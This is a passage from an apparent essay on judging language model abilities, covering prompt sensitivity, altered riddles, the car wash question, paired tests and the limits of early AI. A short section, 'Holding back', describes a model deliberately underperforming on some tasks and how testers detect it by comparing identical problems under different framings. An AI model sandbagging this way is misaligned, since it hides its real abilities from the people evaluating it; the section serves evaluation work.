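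Davis published every example he ran with this prompt. He concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was certainly not reliable. That is probably the fairest assessment of the whole episode. The model had some ability to detect absurdity, though a poor one, and Hofstadter's questions could not reveal it.

Further training soon made the special wording largely unnecessary. Commenters on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's examples correctly without any warning, though one added that it still often made things up. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred, and people would rather see it object to a question about the record for walking across the sea than make up a record.

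Hofstadter has since changed his mind about the technology. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned". He was astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He thought GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but feared that this would change very soon. He described a long series of surprises, from chess and Go to translation and poetry, so his reversal is better evidence about the pace of progress than about what GPT-3 understood in 2022.

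### An ability and its display

The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965. A speaker who knows English grammar perfectly still starts sentences badly and loses track of long ones, so a linguist describing that knowledge has to disregard these mistakes. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

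Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student may pass an exam by cheating, and a well-prepared student may fail out of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers usually doubt that a language model's good results show competence, but take its bad results at face value. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), traces the case for applying the distinction between performance and competence to machines back to a 2020 article by the psychologist Chaz Firestone. The textbook gives the example of a child who may fail a test about other people's false beliefs simply because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

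The form of a test can also hide an ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested whether models follow the grammar of pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was better, and it had to reply with 1 or 2. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often produced better results. Stating a judgment about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it while following the grammar itself.

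Something inside the network can also hide an ability. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on wrap-around addition. At one stage it had formed a method that worked for any sum, but it still got unfamiliar sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. It improved when further training removed the memorised answers. Before then, no rewording of the questions would have revealed the method, and the researchers found it only by examining the network's internal calculations.

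Comparing models with people needs particular care, as a dispute about nested sentences shows. In "The dogs that the boy who the teachers know feeds are hungry", the verb "are" must agree with "dogs", although "boy" and "teachers" come between them. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled such sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences.

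Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few examples, meant to match the preparation the people had received. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. The original comparison had measured the difference in preparation along with any difference in ability.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", of judging other creatures against an inflated picture of human competence. Someone makes this mistake if they dismiss people's errors as slips but expect a network to be nearly perfect before crediting it with grammar. A fair comparison would either discount slips for both or count them for both.

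### One wrong answer and the prompts nobody tried

Gwern concluded from the GPT-3 episode that sampling, which means collecting a model's answers, can prove that the model has some knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. One working prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it can't would require trying every possible prompt, which nobody has done.

Researchers can therefore underrate a model by giving every model the same prompt. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* tested this on its 115 problems where small models had beaten large ones. It reran three models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and four with 32 to 405 billion, first with the standard prompt and then with answers limited to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

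With the standard prompt, the small models scored 84.4 percent and the large ones 40.2 percent. When they had to be brief, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, which left the small models 14.8 points ahead. The effect varied greatly across the five tests that supplied the problems.

| Source of the problems | Small models' lead, standard prompt (points) | Small models' lead, brief answers (points) |
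|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The large models overtook the small ones on two of the five tests, and brevity didn't help at all on BoolQ. According to the paper, large models elaborate too much, which leads to errors. This conflicts slightly with the evidence that written steps help, but both can be true if steps help only on problems that need them.

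Davis's objection to Alexander's retests also applies to the size of the improvement. The large models had done badly on these problems with the standard prompt, so almost any change of wording might have improved their results on some of them. A better comparison would have added a prompt that changed something irrelevant. Still, the reversal on the two tests is hard to reconcile with the idea that the large models lacked the skill.

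### Holding back

Some failures come from a lack of motivation rather than a lack of ability or a badly worded question. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself and still leave the mark alone because it has no interest in removing it.

Training could likewise leave a language model with a tendency to work below its ability on certain kinds of task. It would then do those tasks poorly even when the question was clear and it had the necessary skill.

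A tester can check for this by giving the model the same problems in two sessions, described differently in each. Suppose the model solves far fewer coding problems when the tester describes them as work for an arms manufacturer than when the tester describes them as practice for students. A lack of skill can't explain the difference, because the problems are the same. Someone who saw only the results from the arms manufacturer session would underestimate the model.

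A tester needs to see a clear difference between a model's results on the same work before suspecting it of holding back. Many mistakes are just mistakes, and there is no reason to think that a model miscounts coffee mugs on purpose.

### A fair second try

Gwern's rule lets a defender explain away every failure by blaming the prompt, in which case the claim that the model has the ability no longer predicts anything. Critics are right to reject this reasoning. A defender who blames the prompt should have to say what was wrong with it and show that correcting it changes the result.

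Even then, people can disagree about which skills count as part of the ability. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. If A B C becomes A B E, for example, M N O should become M N Q. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without running code.

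Millière and Rathkopf side mostly with Webb's team. They accept that people also have to keep count, but people can do so easily by looking back at the shuffled alphabet. This is a reasonable defence of the models' grasp of analogies. It is less helpful to someone who wants to use a model on unfamiliar analogies, since that person needs the model to count too.

Retrying a question with a new prompt is fair only under a few conditions, the most obvious being that the prompt must not contain the answer. Around 1900 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's posture changed slightly, and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A prompt can also give away an answer unintentionally. The warning about nonsense gave GPT-3 part of the answer, though it didn't indicate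 which questions were nonsensical.

The tester should also choose the prompt before seeing the results. A model that guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5 percent chance of getting eight or more right. If someone tries twenty prompts and the guesses are independent across prompts, the chance that at least one prompt does this well is about two in three. Reporting only the best prompt would make guessing look like an ability.

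Finally, the prompt has to work on new questions. Sabeti's GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. He saw that every example in his prompt that began with "How" was nonsense, so he added two sensible ones and asked about the hard drive again. GPT-3 accepted the question, and he counted this as a success. The correction was sensible, but only new "How" questions could show whether it worked in general. The new questions should include sensible ones as well as absurd ones, since a model that answered "yo be real" to everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of nonsense.

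Lampinen's retest does well by these standards. The examples in the prompt showed the models what kind of task it was, and the harder test sentences were more deeply nested than the ones people had faced. If a model still fails after several such attempts by people who wanted it to succeed, that is real evidence that it lacks the ability, though it can never rule out that another prompt would work.

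A success needs the same scrutiny. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's. Perhaps the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 2017 of a broader mistake, in which people see a program perform a task and assume it knows everything that a person who could do the task would know. Someone who can label a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park can also say what shape a frisbee is and whether it is good to eat, but a program that produces the same label may be unable to do either. Similarly, anyone who saw GPT-3's 14 correct rejections out of 15, but not its response to a question about piano lessons, would probably think it was good at recognising nonsense.

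## Familiar wording that overrides the question

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solver has to explain how. The traditional answer is that Friday is the horse's name. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. Language models given altered riddles like this often answer as if there were still a trick.

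The altered riddle is clearly worded and needs almost no calculation, but it resembles a much better-known question with a different answer. Errors like this are critics' best evidence that language models only match patterns. In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*, the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama says that a correct answer to a logic puzzle proves only that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of such logic.

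Training encourages this behavior. A model learns by predicting how texts continue, and nearly every text that opens like the cowboy riddle goes on to mention the horse. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 such texts have the trick answer. A model that ignores the second day named in the riddle and always predicts the horse will be right 999 times, so training does very little to make it use that word. The habit rarely causes errors until someone deliberately writes the other version.

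### A sliding puzzle one move from solved

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) produced this type of failure in a small model trained only on the 15 puzzle. The puzzle is a four-by-four tray with 15 numbered tiles and a gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in an invented language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and the full stop marks the end. An ordinary program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia trained a model of the same type as ChatGPT to imitate the resulting sentences.

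The model then solved 99.9 percent of 3,000 new boards. It can't have looked the solutions up, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from finished, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where the correct output was just the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities of over 97 percent.

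Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million starting boards in the training data would probably include none that close. But every solution in the training data passes through a position one move from finished, just before the full stop, and the model almost always got that last move right. It failed when the same position came at the start of a sentence. There it began a long solution, because the starting boards in its training data were well scrambled and followed by long solutions.

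A commercial model has seen far more varied text, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a model fails in this way. It is still a clear counterexample to step 2 of the toy objection. Anyone who saw only the one-move board would conclude that the model can't solve the puzzle, but it solves almost every scrambled board. The experiment should also worry enthusiasts, because the new boards were a fair test by the usual standards and didn't reveal the weakness.

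### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial and open models on the cowboy question and 29 other riddles. They took the riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Each model answered both versions of every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

The models got 84.9 percent of the real riddles right and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People got 50.5 percent of the real riddles right and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. Overall, the models scored 67.9 percent and the people 65.8 percent. A test with only one kind of riddle would have made one group look far better than the other.

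To test whether memorization was the cause, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some of the models reproduced many of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is only a correlation, but a general weakness at reasoning is unlikely to make the same model better at the original and worse at the altered version.

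The models had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, without written reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapted when the trick was gone, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

Writing out the steps helps with such puzzles, but it did not solve the problem for slightly older models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles on models released up to May 2025, which were told to reason before answering. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, where they often confidently repeated the stock solution. More structured prompts raised the scores but did not close the gap. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern for 97 well-known puzzles, each with a version edited to make the answer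 obvious.

A model that treats an altered riddle as a typing error may be serving most of its users well, because people who type a famous riddle slightly wrong usually want the famous answer. A question that ends with "How is that possible?" also suggests that there is something to explain. This defence doesn't apply when the familiar reading is plainly no use to anyone.

Models also do this outside riddles. The video games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be unfamiliar, but according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook them for Tetris, Frogger and other classics. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and played accordingly. GPT-6 Astra has since completed nearly all of the games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so the mistake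 was not permanent.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

This question followed a familiar general pattern rather than a famous riddle, since the usual advice for a distance of 50 metres is to walk. It became very popular with sceptics because nobody needs special knowledge to answer it.

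Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. As Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only 11 chose "drive" on a single try. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. The five were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. (Ten out of ten is good but not conclusive. A model that is right 80 percent of the time would manage it about once in nine attempts.)

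Some of the explanations were odder than the answers. Perplexity's model Sonar first recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten reruns it gave the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still chose "walk".

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the same question by choosing one of two buttons, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Nearly three in ten people got it wrong, but it is hard to believe they didn't know that a car has to be at the car wash. They probably answered too fast. Since a wrong answer doesn't prove that a person lacks the knowledge, it doesn't prove that a model lacks it either.

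Some people blamed the question for leaving too much out. IBM scientist Chris Hay said in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" mode switched off. Opper's results support this only in part. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, GPT-5.2 was never right, and the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time.

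### Distance against the need for a car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined size more closely with seven open models of between 4 and 120 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards one answer, using the score

s = ln(p(walk) / p(drive))

where p is the probability the model gives to each word. This is the log-odds of walking. At zero the two answers are equally likely. A score of +2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive", and −2.4 makes "drive" about 11 times as likely as "walk".

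The researchers also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked matching questions about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The table gives the average score for a car wash 100 metres away, then the shortest distance tested at which each model preferred driving.

| Model | Score at 100 m | Prefers driving to the car wash from | Prefers driving to the coffee shop from |
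|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | not within 100 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m |

Larger models did not consistently do better. The 14-billion-parameter model leaned towards walking far more than the 8-billion one, and the 32-billion model more than the 27-billion one. Only the largest model preferred driving, and with just one model of that size, we can't tell whether size was the reason.

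The comparison with coffee is more revealing. A model that treated the car as a requirement would prefer driving at every distance, so its car wash scores would stay below zero and hardly change as the distance grew. In all seven models the scores instead fell with distance in much the same way as for coffee, only lower by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ, a negative number, is the effect of needing the car. For GPT-OSS-20B at 10 metres, the coffee score was +4.6 and the average δ was −2.0, which predicts a car wash score of +2.6. The measured score was +2.7, so the model recommended walking. The effect was only slightly stronger in GPT-OSS-120B, with a δ of −2.5. That model answered correctly because it favoured walking only slightly even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of +0.9.

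Mentioning the car wash always moved the models towards driving, so they did not ignore the purpose of the trip, but they gave it too little weight against a short distance. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly even though it combined purpose and distance in much the same way as the models that failed, which is why one correct answer is weak evidence of understanding.

The scores come from the first word of an immediate answer, so they don't measure what the models would do after reasoning. The set-up evidently matters a lot, since GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six versions of the question that Li and colleagues used but chose it in only one of Opper's ten tries.

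Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on 500 everyday questions they had written, to see whether the car wash was a special case. Accuracy averaged 61.5 percent when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car. It was between about 82 and 93 percent for other unstated requirements, such as whether a shop is open or offers the service. When they weakened the misleading cue, for instance by placing the car wash farther away, accuracy rose from 70 percent to 76 and then 84.

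### Getting the model to state the goal

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), independent researcher Heejin Jo looked for the part of a prompt that would correct the mistake. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions, with the distance set at 100 metres. One addition to the prompt was STAR, a template that job candidates use in interviews. It makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

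| Added to the question | Correct first answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role, and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 |
| Role and STAR template | 17 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

The facts helped much less than the template, even though they included the car's location in the user's driveway. If the question had simply left too much out, the facts should have helped more.

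The results also contradict Wunderlich's claim in Opper's report that the right answer is not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those models, and it answered correctly 17 times out of 20 with a template that contained no information about cars.

The template seems to work because of the line where Claude states the task. In all 17 correct answers, Claude wrote that the goal was to get the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it wrote that the goal was to get the person there. Once the written goal includes the car, the model can use that in everything it writes afterwards, much as it can use the intermediate products in a long multiplication.

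*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo's follow-up two weeks later, found that this benefit can disappear when the template is part of a longer prompt. It tested the prompt from InterviewMate, the interview-coaching product where Jo had first noticed the effect, which includes the same template. With the short prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100. With the template inside InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model got none of 20 right with one user profile and six of 20 right with another.

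Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In one test, Claude wrote "Short answer: Walk" and went through the template. It then reasoned correctly that the car had to be there and recommended driving, but it had already given its first answer.

This explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate, set limits on length and added many unrelated rules. The two user profiles gave different results even though the order of the instructions was the same, so something besides order must have mattered. Jo did not run the obvious check of removing only the answer-first instructions from the long prompt. The result does show that a prompt that works alone may not work in a real product.

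### Knowing the fact and using it

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that fall for such questions lack the relevant common sense or fail to apply it. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil but include numbers that suggest a calculation. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, and others involve filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not go ahead with the plan.

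All 12 models did badly. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 54.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5 percent, and eight scored below 30 percent. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

The researchers kept requests that a strong model got wrong and rewrote the ones it got right, so the scores are low partly by design and don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The ranking of the models and the effect of the extra numbers are more informative than the scores.

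In many cases a model mentioned the problem but still produced the impossible plan. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90 percent of the answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the knowledge was present and that the task had suppressed it.

The conclusion is right for these cases but less surprising than it sounds, because the models had already shown the knowledge by mentioning the problem. The researchers did not repeat the check on answers that never mentioned it, which made up 31.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 59.7 percent of DeepSeek R1's. Missing knowledge could still explain some of those answers.

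Jo's results on the car wash question suggest the same thing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given neither the template nor the extra facts and recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself almost every time. The question was leading, but the model probably couldn't have used the hint if it had no idea that the car had to be at the car wash.

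### Earlier findings

Researchers had predicted errors of this kind well before the car wash question. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded the message correctly 51 percent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

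For example, suppose the correct decoding is an odd sentence. The coded letters favour it over a common sentence by 20 to 1, but the common sentence is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text. A system that combines both kinds of evidence will prefer the common sentence by 5 to 1 and decode the message wrongly. The same researchers later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall but still did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones.

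Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse in the same year. A model that has learned from its training text that A is B often can't say that B is A. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the child only 33 percent of the time. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his but does little to make his name more likely after hers.

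The finding still holds for facts that a model has to recall from training, but it is narrower than it first seemed. A model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, and developers can reduce the problem by including reversed sentences in the training data. Comparing models with people isn't simple, since psychologists have needed long investigations to find out how well people recall a learned pair in reverse order.

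*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, had the most influence on the wider debate. It turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to the next. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. Several of the researchers later worked on Apple's paper about the Tower of Hanoi.

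Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that much of this variation was what chance would produce. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score is

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

so its scores on different sets will mostly fall between 72 and 88 even if it finds every set equally hard. Many of the individual drops were too small to be distinguished from this. The critics also noted that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

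Another result from the same paper has held up better. When the researchers added an irrelevant remark to a problem, such as "five of the kiwis were rather small", models often subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by as much as 65 percent, which is too much to be explained by chance. School problems with the names changed are no longer a serious test for systems that help to prove research theorems, but Wu and colleagues' results show that irrelevant numbers could still mislead leading models in 2026.

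### A patch or a repair

Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, says that the car wash question no longer works on chatbots because it is on Reddit and the models have learned it. If so, a correct answer today means very little. The public prompts in Scott Alexander's image bet raised the same worry about contamination.

A developer can patch a simple failure or repair it. A patched model passes the famous question but still fails new questions of the same kind, or gives the trick answer where there is no trick, and a repair fixes both problems. For example, a patched model would tell its user to drive to the car wash 50 metres away even to buy a gift card, because it has replaced one familiar answer with another.

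The first models to answer correctly and consistently, Claude Opus 4.6 and four others, had almost certainly not been patched to do so. Opper published its results four days after the original post, too soon for developers to have trained and released models with the answer.

To tell the two apart, a tester needs pairs of questions. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs in which changing a word or two removes the hidden requirement. For example, a question about moving a couch becomes one about a lamp, which a person can carry. The models had never seen the pairs, because the researchers fixed the wording before they questioned any model. Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The table shows results for five of the models and for the people who checked the questions.

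| | Right when a requirement applies | Right when an object must be at the destination | Wrongly applies a requirement that is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% |
| People | 96% | not reported | 10% |

The difference between the first and last columns measures whether an answer depends on the requirement. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100 percent in the first column, but its difference would be zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro's difference is 87.6 points before rounding, compared with 86.7 for people. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed. All ten models wrongly applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one,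 so a test with only trick questions would have overrated all of them.

GPT-5.4 had neither a patch nor a repair, since it still missed more than half of the questions most like the car wash question. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement in this test, and all its wrong answers came from applying a requirement that wasn't there. A general preference for the cautious choice may partly explain its perfect record on the original question, but it can't fully explain it, because the model changed its answer correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs.

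The same test casts some doubt on whether prompting can fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three helpful-sounding instructions on four models, such as telling the model to list the necessary conditions before answering. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model reliably improved results, by about four points. When they asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important resource was missing, the rate at which it applied absent requirements rose by 31 points, and it did no better when the requirement was real.

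Jo's experiments had no control question like the gift card one, so the template could have worked partly by making Claude favour driving in general. The task lines make this less likely, but only a paired test could rule it out. Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether a plan is feasible raised scores considerably. But all of their requests were impossible, so a model that had become more likely to call any plan infeasible would have improved just as much.

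Automatic grading can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 about the hidden requirement and had it grade answers. On questions from which the requirement had been removed, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

A model's ranking depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best of the ten models on the paired questions, yet it avoided only 14.4 percent of the impossible requests in Wu and colleagues' test and came tenth out of 12. The paired test offers two options, one of which is right, while the other test requires the model to point out, unprompted, that a plan can't work, which is clearly harder. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, so the figures don't describe GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

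A forum essay, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, gives the best reason for taking such failures seriously. According to the essay, models would have no difficulty with the failed tasks if developers trained them on those tasks. But their other training has not already made such simple tasks easy, which casts doubt on whether systems of this kind can handle anything truly new. On this argument, training models on the failed tasks does not solve the problem, because the next unfamiliar question will require more training.

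This is a much better argument than the car wash joke, and paired tests can check it. If general training never carried over to new questions of this type, no model should do well on unpublished pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people on them, and several other models were not far behind. GPT-5.4 scored 47 percent, so the carry-over is still incomplete, but models of the same general kind differ so much that it is hard to blame the approach for the whole failure.

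## Limits that belong to the approach

In a few cases the critics were right to blame the approach. Most AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s searched through possibilities using hand-written rules, and they did well on small artificial problems. Critics predicted that these methods would not extend to larger problems, and they mostly didn't. According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, disappointment was the main theme of AI from the 1950s to the early 2000s, apart from a short boom in expert systems.

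### SHRDLU and its blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. The program held typed conversations about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one its arm was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU identified what "it" referred to, moved anything that was in the way and carried out the order. It could also explain why it had moved a particular block. A user could define a "steeple" in one sentence as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU could then build one.

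SHRDLU could do this because its world was tiny and it had a complete list of facts about that world. Each word was linked to a small procedure that consulted or changed the list. If the user claimed to own the blue blocks, SHRDLU tagged them as owned and could later answer questions about who owned what. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out in 1977 that the program therefore had a record of what was owned but no concept of owning. It could not have answered whether a person still owns a block after selling it. Someone would have had to write procedures for selling, lending, stealing and inheriting, and make them all work together.

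Winograd later recalled working through SHRDLU's famous sample conversation line by line. Nobody had tried to make the program good enough for a stranger to use.

### How the number of cases grows

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and identified the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of its disappointments. A search program has to consider combinations of things, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of things. Lighthill thought programs avoided this problem only when their makers built in a great deal of human knowledge about the specific task. After his report, the British government cut most of its support for the field.

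SHRDLU's blocks world shows how fast the growth is. The table below gives the number of ways to arrange distinct blocks in stacks, ignoring where each stack stands. Three blocks can stand separately (1 way), form a stack of two beside a single block (6 ways), or form one stack (6 ways), for a total of 13.

| Blocks | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |
| 12 | 12,470,162,233 |
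| 20 | about 330,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

A computer that checks a billion arrangements a second would finish the list for 10 blocks in less than a tenth of a second, but would need more than 10,000 years for 20 blocks. Faster machines hardly help, since a computer a thousand times as fast could finish the list for only 12 blocks in the time the first computer takes for 10.

Anyone who knows about blocks can easily avoid the problem by putting every block on the table, then building the desired stacks from the bottom up. For 20 blocks, this takes at most 40 moves and no search. But this trick is useless for translating a letter or diagnosing a fever, and a programmer would have to find another for each of those tasks. The limit therefore belonged to the approach of the time, which was search guided by hand-written knowledge.

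The fault lay in the methods used on the early problems, not in the problems' small size. The Communications of the ACM columnist studied computer science in the early 1990s, when every course used toy-sized exercises. The database exercises were small versions of methods that worked on real problems, while the search techniques taught as AI "would collapse if used in earnest". In terms of McCarthy's comparison with testing samples of steel, only the database exercises tested the steel that goes into the bridge.

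### The successful first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), objected to the way researchers extrapolated from their early results. In translation, game playing and problem solving, he saw quick success on easy cases, then slower progress, then disappointment. He used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term for the mistake, "the fallacy of the successful first step", which means assuming that an approach that works at first will reach the final goal if researchers keep going.

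Dreyfus started from a program's success, not from its failures as the toy objection does. SHRDLU passed its simple tests, and he argued that this didn't show the method could handle harder ones. He was right, and the same applies to a language model that passes an exam. But this argument only removes a reason for optimism. To predict failure, Dreyfus also had to claim that people handle everyday situations with skills that nobody can write down as rules.

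This second claim has held up well against systems made of rules. It has less force against neural networks, because nobody writes the rules for them. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recognised this difference in 1988, though they doubted that a network very unlike a human brain would generalise as people do. Dreyfus was also a poor judge of what programs could do at particular tasks. He mocked chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967.

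### What one layer cannot compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of trained connections can't do some very simple tasks.

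A perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by its weight, w₁ or w₂, and adds the results. If the sum is greater than a threshold θ, it outputs 1, and otherwise 0. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

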